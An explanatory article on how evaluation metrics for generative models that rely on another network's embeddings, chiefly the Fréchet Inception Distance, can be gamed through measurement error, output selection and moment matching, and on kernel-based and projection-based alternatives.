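# Gaming evaluations built on another network's embedding space

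## How one network grades another's output

A generative model is a neural network that produces images, text, sound or video. To test whether a new model is better than an old one, developers usually pass its output through a second neural network with fixed weights and compute a score from the result. The fixed network and its scoring rule form a grader. The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which researchers have used to rank image generators since 2017. Graders with other designs score translations, chatbot answers and video.

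*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) points out that such a metric also guides the choice of architecture, sampling method and training settings. A score with that much influence can be gamed, meaning that it rises without a matching rise in the quality it stands for. Gaming need not be deliberate, and how easily it happens depends on exactly what the grader computes.

### Why a network does the grading

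Human judgement is what counts for most generated output. Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* that human studies are expensive, hard to scale and sensitive to experimental design. In one large study of image similarity, raters took about three seconds per judgement. At that pace, one rater would need about 42 hours to judge each of the 50,000 images in a standard FID evaluation once. By contrast, the automatic evaluator in *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026), a paper on fast image generators, runs after every 1,250 training updates.

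Simple formulas for comparing images take little compute, but they miss differences that people notice. One such formula adds up the squared differences between two images' pixels. Blurring one of the images hardly changes this sum, though a person sees the damage at once. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 human judgements of which of two altered image patches was closer to an original. Distances between the internal activations of image networks agreed with those judgements far better than the classic formulas did. This was true of networks trained with or without labels. Untrained networks with random weights did much worse, so the agreement with people comes from training on images, even when the training task has nothing to do with grading.

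Comparing texts by their words has the same problem as comparing images by their pixels. BLEU, long the most common metric for machine translation, counts the word sequences that a sentence shares with a reference translation. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) give an example in *BERTScore*, where the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", even though the second sentence has the right meaning, because the first shares more words with the reference.

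### Encoders, embeddings and three families of grader

An encoder is a network that turns an image, a text or a sound into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the input's embedding or feature vector. Many encoders were first built for another purpose. Inception-v3, the encoder behind FID, is a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Without its final step, which names the category, it outputs 2,048 numbers per image. Text encoders such as BERT compute a vector for each word from the whole sentence, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". Researchers hope that inputs people find alike will have embeddings that lie close together.

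Some graders compare one output with one reference. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1. OpenAI offers developers a grader that embeds an answer and a reference answer with its text-embedding-3-large model and returns the cosine. BERTScore applies the same measure word by word.

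Comparing an output with a reference makes sense for translation or for repairing a damaged photograph, but it makes little sense for a generator asked to produce "a dog". *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) observes that many different outputs can be equally valid. FID and similar metrics therefore score a whole set of generated images instead of grading each one. They embed thousands of generated images and thousands of real ones, then measure how far apart the two sets of embeddings are.

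Networks in the remaining family return a grade directly. A regression metric learns to predict the marks that human raters gave to translations, and a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. A language model can also grade without special training if the developer prompts it to. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) calls such judges faster, cheaper and easier to repeat over many examples. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong language models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another.

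### The Fréchet Inception Distance, term by term

Before FID, the standard number for image generators was the Inception Score, which is high when Inception-v3 assigns each generated image confidently to one category and the whole set covers many categories. It never uses real images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, saw this as its main drawback and proposed FID as a replacement:

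$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscript $r$ marks real images and $g$ generated ones. Each $\mu$ is a list of 2,048 averages, one per feature, and the first term is the squared distance between the two lists. It grows when the generated images have, on average, more or less of some feature than the real ones.

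Each $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix, a square table with 2,048 rows and columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries measure how each pair of features varies together. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal. The exponent ½ means the matrix square root, which gives the original matrix when multiplied by itself. If the two covariance matrices are equal, the square root of their product is that same matrix, and the second term is zero. A generator whose images are too similar has too little variance, and the second term penalizes it even if its feature averages match those of the real images.

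With a single feature the formula shrinks to something one can do by hand. The trace term becomes $\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_g^2 - 2\sigma_r\sigma_g$, where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, and that is just a square:

$$\mathrm{FID} = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

Suppose the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the generated data have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The difference in means contributes 1 and the difference in standard deviations contributes 1, so the score is 2, where lower is better.

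For two bell curves with these means and deviations, the same number is also the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn the real curve into the generated one. The movement that achieves this minimum sends every real value $x$ to $1 + x/2$, and the average is again 2. FID is the same minimum for two multidimensional bell curves, or Gaussians, each with the mean and covariance of one set of embeddings. It is therefore a squared distance, which matters below when one FID is divided by another.

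Heusel and colleagues say they used only means and covariances for practical reasons, since a full description of a distribution needs infinitely many such statistics. That led them to choose a Gaussian, which has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, meaning that it assumes the least beyond them.

They then tested FID on celebrity photographs that they damaged in six ways: random noise, blur, black rectangles, a swirl, scattered black and white pixels, and unrelated ImageNet pictures mixed into the set. FID rose steadily with every kind of damage. The Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or, at worst, moved in the wrong direction. This was a fair test of obvious damage, but it had less bearing on how researchers now mostly use FID, which is to compare two good generators whose faults are subtle.

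### The usual procedure

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) describe the routine that most laboratories follow in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*. The evaluator passes the real images through Inception-v3, whose last feature maps form an 8 × 8 grid with 2,048 values at each position, and averages over the grid to get one vector per image. The mean and covariance of these vectors over the training set serve as the fixed reference. The generator then produces 50,000 images, which go through the same steps, and the formula compares the two sets of statistics to give the score. The routine has hardly changed. *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* (2026), for example, uses 50,000 samples and Inception-v3, with 50 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories if the generator accepts a category as input.

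The large sample is needed to estimate the covariance matrix, which has about 2.1 million distinct entries. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *MIND* that with 2,048 images or fewer the estimated matrix is rank-deficient, meaning it shows no variation at all in some directions. Evaluators usually use 10,000 or 50,000 images to stay well above that number.

FID values also depend on details unrelated to the generator. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mention the number of samples, the exact copy of the Inception network and low-level image processing. *Align the Pair* warns that the Inception distance its training-time evaluator computes is not the official FID. Two published values are comparable only if they were computed with the same code and reference statistics.

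The formula is not specific to photographs. Lee and Kim list versions for video, audio and protein structures. The video version, called the Fréchet video distance, uses an encoder trained to recognize human actions.

### Six encoders instead of one

One response to the dependence on Inception-v3 is to compute the same distance with several encoders. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, propose a measure that they call FDr6. For each of six encoders they take the Fréchet distance between the generated images and the ImageNet training set, and divide it by the distance between real validation images and the same training set. (The validation images are 50,000 real photographs that are not part of the training set.) FDr6 is the plain average of the six ratios:

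$$\mathrm{FDr}^6 = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} \frac{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{generated},\ \text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{validation},\ \text{training})}$$

Real validation images score exactly 1, but a generator that perfectly reproduced the training set's statistics would score 0.

The division is necessary because the raw distances vary widely in size. The table gives Yang and colleagues' figures for validation images and for pMF-H, a generator that produces an image in a single pass through its network. The ratios come from unrounded distances.

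| Encoder | What it learned to do | Features | Distance, real validation images | Distance, pMF-H | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | classify labelled photographs | 2,048 | 1.68 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | fill in hidden parts of images, then classify | 1,024 | 56.87 | 65.45 | 1.15 |
| DINOv2 | match views of the same image, without labels | 1,024 | 14.19 | 76.96 | 5.43 |
| MAE | reconstruct hidden parts of images | 1,024 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 6.25 |
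| SigLIP2 | match images with captions | 1,152 | 0.60 | 9.27 | 15.33 |
| CLIP | match images with captions | 1,024 | 5.60 | 65.47 | 11.68 |

If the raw distances for pMF-H were added up, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP would supply 95% of the total and MAE about 0.1%. Yet under MAE the generated images are six times as far from the training set as real images are, while under ConvNeXt-v2 the two distances are nearly equal. *HistoFID* (2026), which applies a similar correction to microscope images of tissue, explains why a ratio helps. Doubling every feature of an encoder quadruples each Fréchet distance, even though the images are the same. This factor of four appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

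For pMF-H, the average of the ratios is 6.87. Yang and colleagues describe a ratio of 2 as "perceptually twice as far" from the training set as real images, which is a slight overstatement. The ratio compares squared distances, so a value of 2 means about 1.4 times as far in the feature space, and whether that distance is perceptual depends on the encoder. The division equalizes the six encoders' values only for real images, so it doesn't give them equal influence on the score. For pMF-H, the two caption-trained encoders account for about two thirds of it.

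Still, other papers soon adopted the measure, including *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) and *Align the Pair, Not the Sample*, which uses the same six divisors. Yang and colleagues describe it as more robust than FID alone but not a substitute for human evaluation, because its value depends on the choice of encoders and it keeps FID's Gaussian assumption.

### Where information gets lost

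Two steps between the images and the final number discard information. The encoder does so for each image separately. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 numbers, and Inception-v3 reduces it to 2,048, keeping what helped with classification. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues stress that these features are one linear step away from the ImageNet category scores, and that training left the network free to ignore anything that does not help to distinguish the categories. Ristori and colleagues raise a related worry that most modern encoders are trained to give the same output when a texture or contour changes slightly, although slight faults in texture and contour often reveal that an image was generated.

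Changing only the encoder can change how well a Fréchet distance agrees with human judgment. Ristori and colleagues compared Fréchet distances with human error rates, the share of cases in which people mistook generated images for real ones or the reverse. A good distance should correlate negatively with the error rate, because generators whose images fool people most should have the smallest distances. For eleven ImageNet generators, the correlation was −0.76 with DINOv2 features, +0.37 with Inception-v3 and +0.52 with SimCLRv2, another encoder trained without labels. On a set of human faces, however, Inception-v3 did slightly better than DINOv2, at −0.61 against −0.50. These figures are rough because there were so few generators, but the difference between −0.76 and +0.52 is hard to attribute to noise alone.

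FID keeps only the mean and covariance of the embeddings, so two very different distributions can be at distance zero, as Berthet and colleagues emphasize. In the one-feature example, suppose the real data again form a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A generator that outputs only the values −2 and +2, each half of the time, has the same mean and standard deviation. Its score is a perfect 0, though it never produces the values around 0 that are most common in the real data. Giving a set of outputs the right mean and covariance in this way is called moment matching.

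Even most of the information in the means and covariances is hidden when the formula reduces them to one number. Lee and Kim took the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had an FID of 14.6 against a set of everyday photographs, and split that score into contributions from separate directions in the feature space. A single direction out of 2,048 contributed 24% of the total. It ran from cluttered scenes to pictures of one simple subject, and the generated images were too far towards the simple end.

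Both losses also occur, in some form, in the other kinds of grader. Cosine similarity discards the length of the vectors, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) counted as identical above. A judge that returns a mark out of ten reduces everything it has computed about an answer to that mark. Because one network both reads and marks the answer, it is harder to tell which step went wrong.

In FID, the two steps are easy to separate, and problems in each need different remedies. A finer statistic can detect differences between sets of embeddings that the mean and covariance miss, but no statistic can recover information the encoder has dropped. If two images have the same feature vector, every score computed from feature vectors treats them as the same image.

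## When a better score counts as gaming

Many image generators now get better FID scores than real photographs. Yang and colleagues point out that ImageNet's validation images score 1.68 against the training set, while many recent generators score about 1.5 or less, although people can still tell the generated images from real ones. Such a score looks suspicious, but the measurement method can also produce surprising scores, so gaming needs an exact definition.

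### A definition and two tests

A system's true score is the score it would get if one grader, under one fixed procedure, could score an unlimited number of its outputs. A change to the system or its outputs games the grader if it improves the true score by more than the change in target quality can account for. In the plainest case, the score improves while quality stays the same or falls. Often a gain is partly real, and only the remainder is gaming. How much quality should improve with a given gain has to be judged from experience. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues write that a 60% cut in FID would normally count as a major breakthrough and should be completely obvious to anyone looking at the images. If nobody can see an improvement after such a cut, most of the cut doesn't reflect better images.

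The most direct test is to show people outputs from before and after the change and ask which are better. But people miss small differences, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues doubt that observers could reliably judge a 10% reduction in FID. A rater who compares two images at a time also can't notice that a generator keeps producing the same few good pictures. Such studies are also hard to repeat. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu attribute this to subtle differences in the interface, the pay and even the date.

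The other test is to score the same outputs with a grader that played no part in the optimization. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to lower its Fréchet distance on Inception features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 training steps, that distance fell by 29.4%, while the distance on CLIP features, which the training did not use, rose by 8.5%. The researchers call this "Fréchet hacking".

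Checking with a second network may not reveal gaming if that network resembles the one whose score was optimized. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected finished images to suit Inception-v3, the Fréchet distance computed with ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, fell almost as much as FID, while the distance computed with CLIP barely changed. Such a small change could also mean that the second network is insensitive, but they point to another comparison in which the images did look better and the CLIP distance fell by about 40%.

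### Measurement error

Measurement error, the gap between a reported score and the true one, can make a generator look better or worse when the generator hasn't changed. The table collects examples from Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, Parmar and colleagues, and *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025). StyleGAN2 is an image generator, here trained on portraits.

| Images | What the evaluator changed | FID before | FID after | Source |
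|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 portraits | 50,000 real and generated images → 5,000 of each | 5.30 | 11.65 | Kynkäänniemi and colleagues |
| StyleGAN2 portraits | TensorFlow's copy of Inception-v3 → PyTorch's copy | 5.30 | 3.69 | Kynkäänniemi and colleagues |
| StyleGAN2 portraits, higher resolution | resizing method, for the generated images only | 2.98 | 7.45 | Parmar and colleagues |
| StyleGAN2 portraits, higher resolution | resizing method, for both sets | 2.98 | 2.75 | Parmar and colleagues |
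| Real portraits, compared with themselves | lossless files → JPEG at quality 75 | 0 | 20.96 | Parmar and colleagues |
| An ImageNet generator | random categories → 50 images per category | 1.28 | 1.13 | *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* |

Resizing matters because Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so larger ones have to be shrunk first. A correct method averages over a wider area the more it shrinks the image. The FID code for TensorFlow and PyTorch used a fixed width, which leaves jagged edges and makes hair look noisy. Parmar and colleagues resized the same real portraits both ways and measured an FID of 4.34 between the two versions, more than the 2.98 between real and generated portraits under consistent resizing. Such mismatches are easy to introduce because researchers often reuse reference statistics that another group computed with different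 software. When real and generated images both go through the fixed-width method, the score improves slightly, probably because the damage hides some of the differences between them.

JPEG compression discards detail that people hardly notice. At quality 75, the default in a common Python image library, it raises the FID of real images in a dataset of small portraits by about 21 points. Recent methods tested on that dataset typically differ by less than one point.

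Sample count works differently, since small samples push FID upward on average. With a single feature of standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of $N$ images misses the true mean by an error whose square averages $\sigma^2/N$. FID squares the difference between means, so errors in either direction add to it. Errors in the covariance matrix add more. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that for large $N$

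$$\mathrm{FID}_N \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N}$$

where $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ is the score with unlimited generated images. Their remedy is to compute FID at several sample sizes, plot it against $1/N$ and extend the line to zero. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) gives figures for one generator with an FID of 5.20 at 50,000 images. Its $K$ is 28,652, so the bias is 28,652/50,000, or 0.57, and the corrected score is 4.63. At 10,000 images the formula gives about 7.5.

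The constant $K$ depends on the generator, so using equal sample counts doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chong and Forsyth trained two generators of identical design and found that which one had the better FID depended on $N$. Their conclusion that no comparison at a finite sample size is reliable now looks too strong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, measured the error for seven ImageNet generators, using estimates from 300,000 images as the reference. The error averaged 3.59 at 10,000 images and 0.63 at 50,000, where its standard deviation across generators was only 0.03. For generators like these, using the same sample count removes most of the distortion from comparisons, though a lead of a few hundredths remains doubtful.

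Leads that small do occur. Some evaluators draw a random category for each of the 50,000 images, and others generate exactly 50 images per category. *AlphaFlow* (2025) reports that balancing the categories lowers FID by up to 10% but barely affects distances under DINOv2 and CLIP. Most of this reduction is again sample-count bias, because random draws add noise to the category frequencies. In *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens*, $K$ is 34,131 for random categories and 28,652 for balanced ones, which changes FID by 0.11 at 50,000 images.

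*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* compares its model with a rival, REPA-E, under both protocols. Lower scores are better, and REPA-E is ahead with random categories (1.26 to 1.28) but behind with balanced ones (1.15 to 1.13). Comparing one model's balanced score with the other's random score would widen the gap from 0.02 to 0.13. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) notes that many papers don't state the details of their protocol.

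An evaluator can separate measurement error from gaming by scoring both systems again with the same code and many more images. If the difference disappears, it was measurement error, and if it remains, it may be gaming. The two can occur together. In *What FID Hides* (2026), an optimizer started from noise and adjusted 512 images until their Inception statistics approached those of a real set. The images were unrecognizable, yet they scored 24.7, better than the 58.6 that held-out real photographs scored against the same set. Nearly all of that 58.6 is small-sample error, and the optimized images avoided much of it because the optimizer had fitted them to the statistics used for grading.

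### Selecting, altering and training

The least invasive way to improve a score is to leave every output unchanged and choose which ones to report. For example, *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) reports each model's best FID across a range of guidance settings, which control how strongly an image must fit the requested category. The settings ran from 1.0 to 4.0 in steps of 0.2, so each reported score is the lowest of sixteen. This is open and normal practice, and the chosen setting may well produce the best-looking images too, but the choice rests on the score alone. Selection can't produce an image that the generator would never have made, but Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still cut FID by more than half on most of their datasets by choosing among finished images.

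Altering the outputs removes that limit. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on JPEG photographs of churches. Its FID improved from 4.00 with lossless output to 3.48 when they slightly compressed the generated images. The generator had only partly learned to reproduce the compression traces in the training photographs, and compressing its output added more of them. This is a borderline case, since the images did become more like the training data. But nobody wants compression traces in a picture of a church, so the gain is gaming under the definition above.

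Training has the widest effect, because it can change everything the system produces. Until recently, FID influenced training mostly through developers' choices, but Yang and colleagues now use Fréchet distances as the training objective.

The definition does not depend on intent. Compressing church pictures as JPEGs improves the score by 0.52, whether someone does it to raise the score or their software saves JPEG files by default. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe FID as prone to "intentional or accidental distortions". Intent does affect the chance of discovery, because a developer who believes a gain is real has little reason to investigate it.

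### Blind spots and the perceptual null space

A grader's features can differ from human perception in two ways. One is a blind spot, a difference that people notice but the features miss or barely register. For example, a viewer notices at once if one eye in a portrait sits lower than the other, but ImageNet has no category for faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of a portrait influence FID most, averaged over 50,000 generated images. These parts were mostly outside the face, in areas that Inception-v3 uses to recognize objects such as seat belts and bow ties.

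The perceptual null space, a term from the same paper, consists of image changes that affect the score although people see no difference in quality. Saving a photograph as a JPEG is a familiar example, and the table shows how much that can change FID.

Gao and colleagues showed that FID can improve while image quality gets worse. They froze a generator and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images, with low FID as the only goal. The noise was clearly visible, yet FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56. This is worse than a blind spot, where a drop in quality doesn't harm the score, or the null space, where the score can improve with no gain in quality. They call this a "blind direction" of the features, but the noise did change the features, in a way that improved the score.

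### The argument for widespread gaming

These pieces fit together into an argument that gaming is a general problem and not a collection of oddities:

1. The grader discards information about the outputs.
2. Outputs can differ in quality within what it discards, or differ in score without differing in quality.
3. Ordinary optimization moves outputs in those directions.
4. The usual checks do not notice.

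If all four premises hold, scores can keep improving long after the outputs have stopped getting better.

The first premise, that graders discard information, still holds even though modern encoders keep a lot of it. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* trained networks to rebuild images from the features of frozen encoders, including DINOv2, and the results closely resemble the originals. But those networks receive 256 feature vectors per image, one for each patch. Each vector has 768 numbers, for a total of 196,608, exactly as many as in the image itself. A Fréchet distance keeps far less than that. Discarding information is harmless by itself, because a grader should discard some things, such as which of two equally good dogs a picture shows.

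The second premise is therefore the one that needs evidence, because people might not care about the lost information either. Distances between network features agree well with human judgements of similarity. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues reply that the feature spaces known to match human judgements hold about six million numbers per image and record where things are, whereas FID uses 2,048 averages. The visible noise that lowers FID confirms the premise for Inception-v3, but every other encoder needs its own test.

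The premise about optimization is the most open to attack. A system may not find exploitable directions even where they exist, because real improvement may be easier. A generator that draws dogs with five legs can improve its score a good deal by drawing them with four, and a developer's usual adjustments are too crude to target unusual regions of a feature space. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, whose paper is largely an attack on FID, concede that when tuning settings improves the score, the results generally do look better to people. Their evidence is informal but draws on a lot of experience, since it comes from conversations with people who had trained over 10,000 generative models. Even training on the score can help, since people preferred Yang and colleagues' trained generators to the original ones. The divergence that Gao and colleagues measured came after 50,000 steps of such training.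 Real gains probably come first, and exploitation follows as they run out. If so, whether the premise holds depends on how hard someone optimizes and how good the system already is.

One objection to the last premise is that checks caught every known case of gaming. Yang and colleagues, for instance, reported outside encoders and a human study alongside their scores. But the checks that most often accompany FID use the same Inception features. One of them, the Kernel Inception Distance, compares the two sets of features without reducing them to a mean and covariance. *What FID Hides* found that, by this measure, the 512 unrecognizable images were as close to the real set as held-out photographs were. Human raters and unrelated encoders are better checks, so the premise depends mostly on how often developers use them.

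## Matching the averages of the features

FID is zero for any two sets of images whose features have the same mean and covariance, because both terms of the formula are then zero. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with five one-dimensional distributions that have the same mean and variance: a bell curve, two curves with two humps each, a flat one and a sharply peaked one.

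*What FID Hides* proves that, as long as the features vary at all, a different distribution has the same mean and covariance. If the features don't follow a Gaussian, the Gaussian with their mean and covariance is an example. If they do, a distribution over a set of isolated points can match them.

This matters because Inception features do not always follow a Gaussian, so their mean and covariance do not fix the whole distribution. Luzi and colleagues tested each of the 2,048 features on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and every one failed a standard test for normality. With so many images, such a test also detects trivial departures, but these are not trivial. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) points out that Inception features are never negative and that about 2% of them are typically exactly zero, which no Gaussian allows. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana,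 Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) adds that a network trained to separate 1,000 categories should produce at least 1,000 clusters.

### Swapping two features

Liu, Wei and colleagues exploited this gap early on in *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). Their encoder was a small classifier of handwritten digits. They found the principal components of the test images' features (uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the features vary along them). They rescaled each component to mean 0 and variance 1, swapped the first two, and undid the rescaling. With standard deviations of 2 and 1, for example, the point (4, 1) becomes (2, 1), then (1, 2), and finally (2, 2).

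The exchange moves nearly every point but leaves the mean and covariance unchanged, so FID stayed at 0. Liu and colleagues also computed a Fréchet distance for each digit separately and averaged the ten results. This class-aware distance rose from 0 to 539.8.

They then adjusted pixels to try to match the exchanged features. Many of the resulting images resembled more than one digit, yet their FID was 72.8, against 73.1 for better-looking samples from a generator. This is weaker evidence than the exchange itself, because the images missed their target features by a wide margin (their FID would otherwise have been near 0) and the researchers had picked generator samples with a comparable score. Still, it shows that two sets of images with nearly the same FID can differ greatly in quality.

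### A recipe for any mean and covariance

Berthet and colleagues give a construction that works for every target. A covariance matrix has perpendicular directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$, its eigenvectors, along which the data are uncorrelated. Call the variances along them $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ and their sum $T$. The recipe puts two points on each direction, at

$$\mu + \sqrt{T}\,u_i \quad\text{and}\quad \mu - \sqrt{T}\,u_i, \qquad \text{each with probability } \frac{\lambda_i}{2T}.$$

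Take two features with mean 0, variances 4 and 1, and no correlation. Then $T = 5$. The points on the first axis are $(\sqrt5, 0)$ and $(-\sqrt5, 0)$, with probability 4/10 = 0.4 each. Those on the second axis are $(0, \sqrt5)$ and $(0, -\sqrt5)$, with probability 0.1 each. The points on each axis balance, so the mean is 0. The variances are

$$0.4 \cdot 5 + 0.4 \cdot 5 = 4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 \cdot 5 + 0.1 \cdot 5 = 1.$$

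The covariance is 0 because every point has a zero in one of its coordinates. These four points therefore have an FID of 0 against any data with the same mean, variances and covariance, including a bell-shaped cloud that is densest at the centre, where none of the four points lies.

The arithmetic is the same with 2,048 features. Each pair of points contributes $2 \cdot \frac{\lambda_i}{2T} \cdot T = \lambda_i$ to the variance along its own direction and nothing along the others, so 4,096 points reproduce the covariance matrix. Ordinary FID code counts every image equally, so a cheat has to repeat images to produce the unequal probabilities. In the two-dimensional case, a cheat would submit ten images, made up of four copies each of two images and one copy each of two others.

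### 4,096 copies of one picture

To test the method on images, Berthet and colleagues started with 4,096 copies of a single picture and assigned each copy one of the 4,096 target vectors. An optimizer then changed each copy's pixels until its Inception features came close to its target. The changes were hardly visible, and the researchers had to magnify them by a factor of 100 to show them. The FID fell to 11.2% of its original value.

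That percentage is relative to a very bad score. Identical copies have no variance, so their FID is the squared distance from their feature vector to the real mean, plus the real data's total variance. A ninth of that may still be poor compared with published generators. But a viewer would see the same picture 4,096 times, and FID's covariance term should penalize that repetition.

### Noise against photographs

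*What FID Hides* describes the opposite case, in which 512 noise images with plenty of variety but no recognizable content scored 24.7, compared with 58.6 for held-out ImageNet photographs. In a repeat with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, the scores were 31.1 and 76.0, respectively.

Both comparisons used only 512 images per set, and the optimizer had fitted the noise to the very reference set that then graded it. Larger experiments in the same paper help to separate the effects of sample size and fitting, although they use feature vectors without making images that have them:

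| Stand-in for real CIFAR-10 features | Vectors per set | FID, stand-in | FID, held-out real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from a Gaussian fitted to the reference (128 components) | 2,500 | 1.16 | 2.52 |
| Two clusters, adjusted to the reference's exact mean and covariance | 2,500 | 0.003 | 19.5 |
| Two clusters, not adjusted to the reference sample | 2,000 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Two clusters, not adjusted to the reference sample | 25,000 | 2.00 | 1.99 |

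The Gaussian draws score about half as much as real data, which sampling error can explain. The score for held-out features reflects sampling error in both those features and the reference, while the score for draws from the reference's own Gaussian reflects only the error in the draws. Adjusting the draws to match the reference statistics exactly removes nearly all of that error, which gives a score of 0.003.

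The last two rows are the fairest comparison. The two-cluster distribution has the mean and covariance of real features in general, but nobody fitted the sample to the reference. Its advantage disappears, and it ties with real data at both sample sizes. So the noise beat the photographs largely because of fitting and small samples, but FID cannot distinguish the two distributions even without fitting, and more data will not change that.

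### Kernel distances

One fix is to describe the features with several Gaussians instead of one. Luzi and colleagues fit 15 to Inception features, compute the Fréchet distance between every real and every generated component, and find the matching with the smallest total distance. This captures clusters that a single Gaussian merges. It also requires estimating 15 covariance matrices from 50,000 images, or about 3,300 images for each matrix of 2.1 million distinct entries.

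Kernel distances avoid fitting Gaussians altogether. A kernel $k$ is a formula for the similarity of two feature vectors. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities within and between the sets:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are random generated vectors, $y$ and $y'$ are random real vectors, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

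The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which Bińkowski and colleagues introduced, is the squared MMD of Inception features with the kernel

$$k(x,y) = \left(\frac{x \cdot y}{d} + 1\right)^3,$$

where $d$ is the number of features. Its main advantage is that small samples do not push it upward. When they compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, KID was essentially zero with 2,000 images, while FID was still about 8.1 with 10,000. A KID estimate can even come out slightly negative by chance.

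KID also compares slightly more of the distribution's shape than FID does. With $s = x \cdot y / d$, its kernel expands to $1 + 3s + 3s^2 + s^3$, so KID compares the averages of single features, of products of two features and of products of three. These are the first, second and third moments. The third moments capture skewness, or lopsidedness, which FID ignores. KID compares no higher moments, and *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), which uses KID for microscope images, warns that a low value therefore need not mean that predictions cover the full distribution.

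The four points from the recipe are symmetric about 0, so all their third-order moments are 0, as they are for a Gaussian with variances 4 and 1. The KID between the two distributions is zero. Their moments first differ at order four, where the average of the first coordinate's fourth power is $0.8 \cdot 25 = 20$ for the points and $3 \cdot 4^2 = 48$ for the Gaussian.

The Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, removes this limit by making MMD a true distance between distributions, which is zero only if they are identical. Jayasumana and colleagues tested it on a two-dimensional mixture of four Gaussians. They moved the components further apart in steps while holding the overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance to the starting distribution was 0.0 at every step, while MMD, multiplied by 1,000, rose from 0 to 244.9.

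Yet under the attack with 4,096 copies, MMD with a Gaussian kernel fell almost as far as FID, to 12.2% of its starting value. The guarantee covers only the value zero, so the distance can become small while the distributions still differ. If the kernel's width $\sigma$ is much larger than the distances between vectors, the kernel is close to $1 - \|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2$, and the squared MMD is approximately $\|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2/\sigma^2$, which compares only the means. If $\sigma$ is much smaller than those distances, almost all pairs have a similarity near zero. Bińkowski and colleagues mention the kernel's rapid decay as a significant problem when there are many features.

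### Sorting along random directions

Berthet and colleagues propose their own replacement, the Monge Inception Distance (MIND), which uses the fact that whole distributions are easy to compare in one dimension. The evaluator picks a random direction in the feature space and projects both sets onto it, which turns each image into a single number. Sorting the two lists pairs the smallest generated value with the smallest real one, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. The average squared difference between paired values measures the least movement needed to turn one list into the other. MIND averages this over up to 1,000 directions and multiplies by $3d$, which brings the values close to those of FID.

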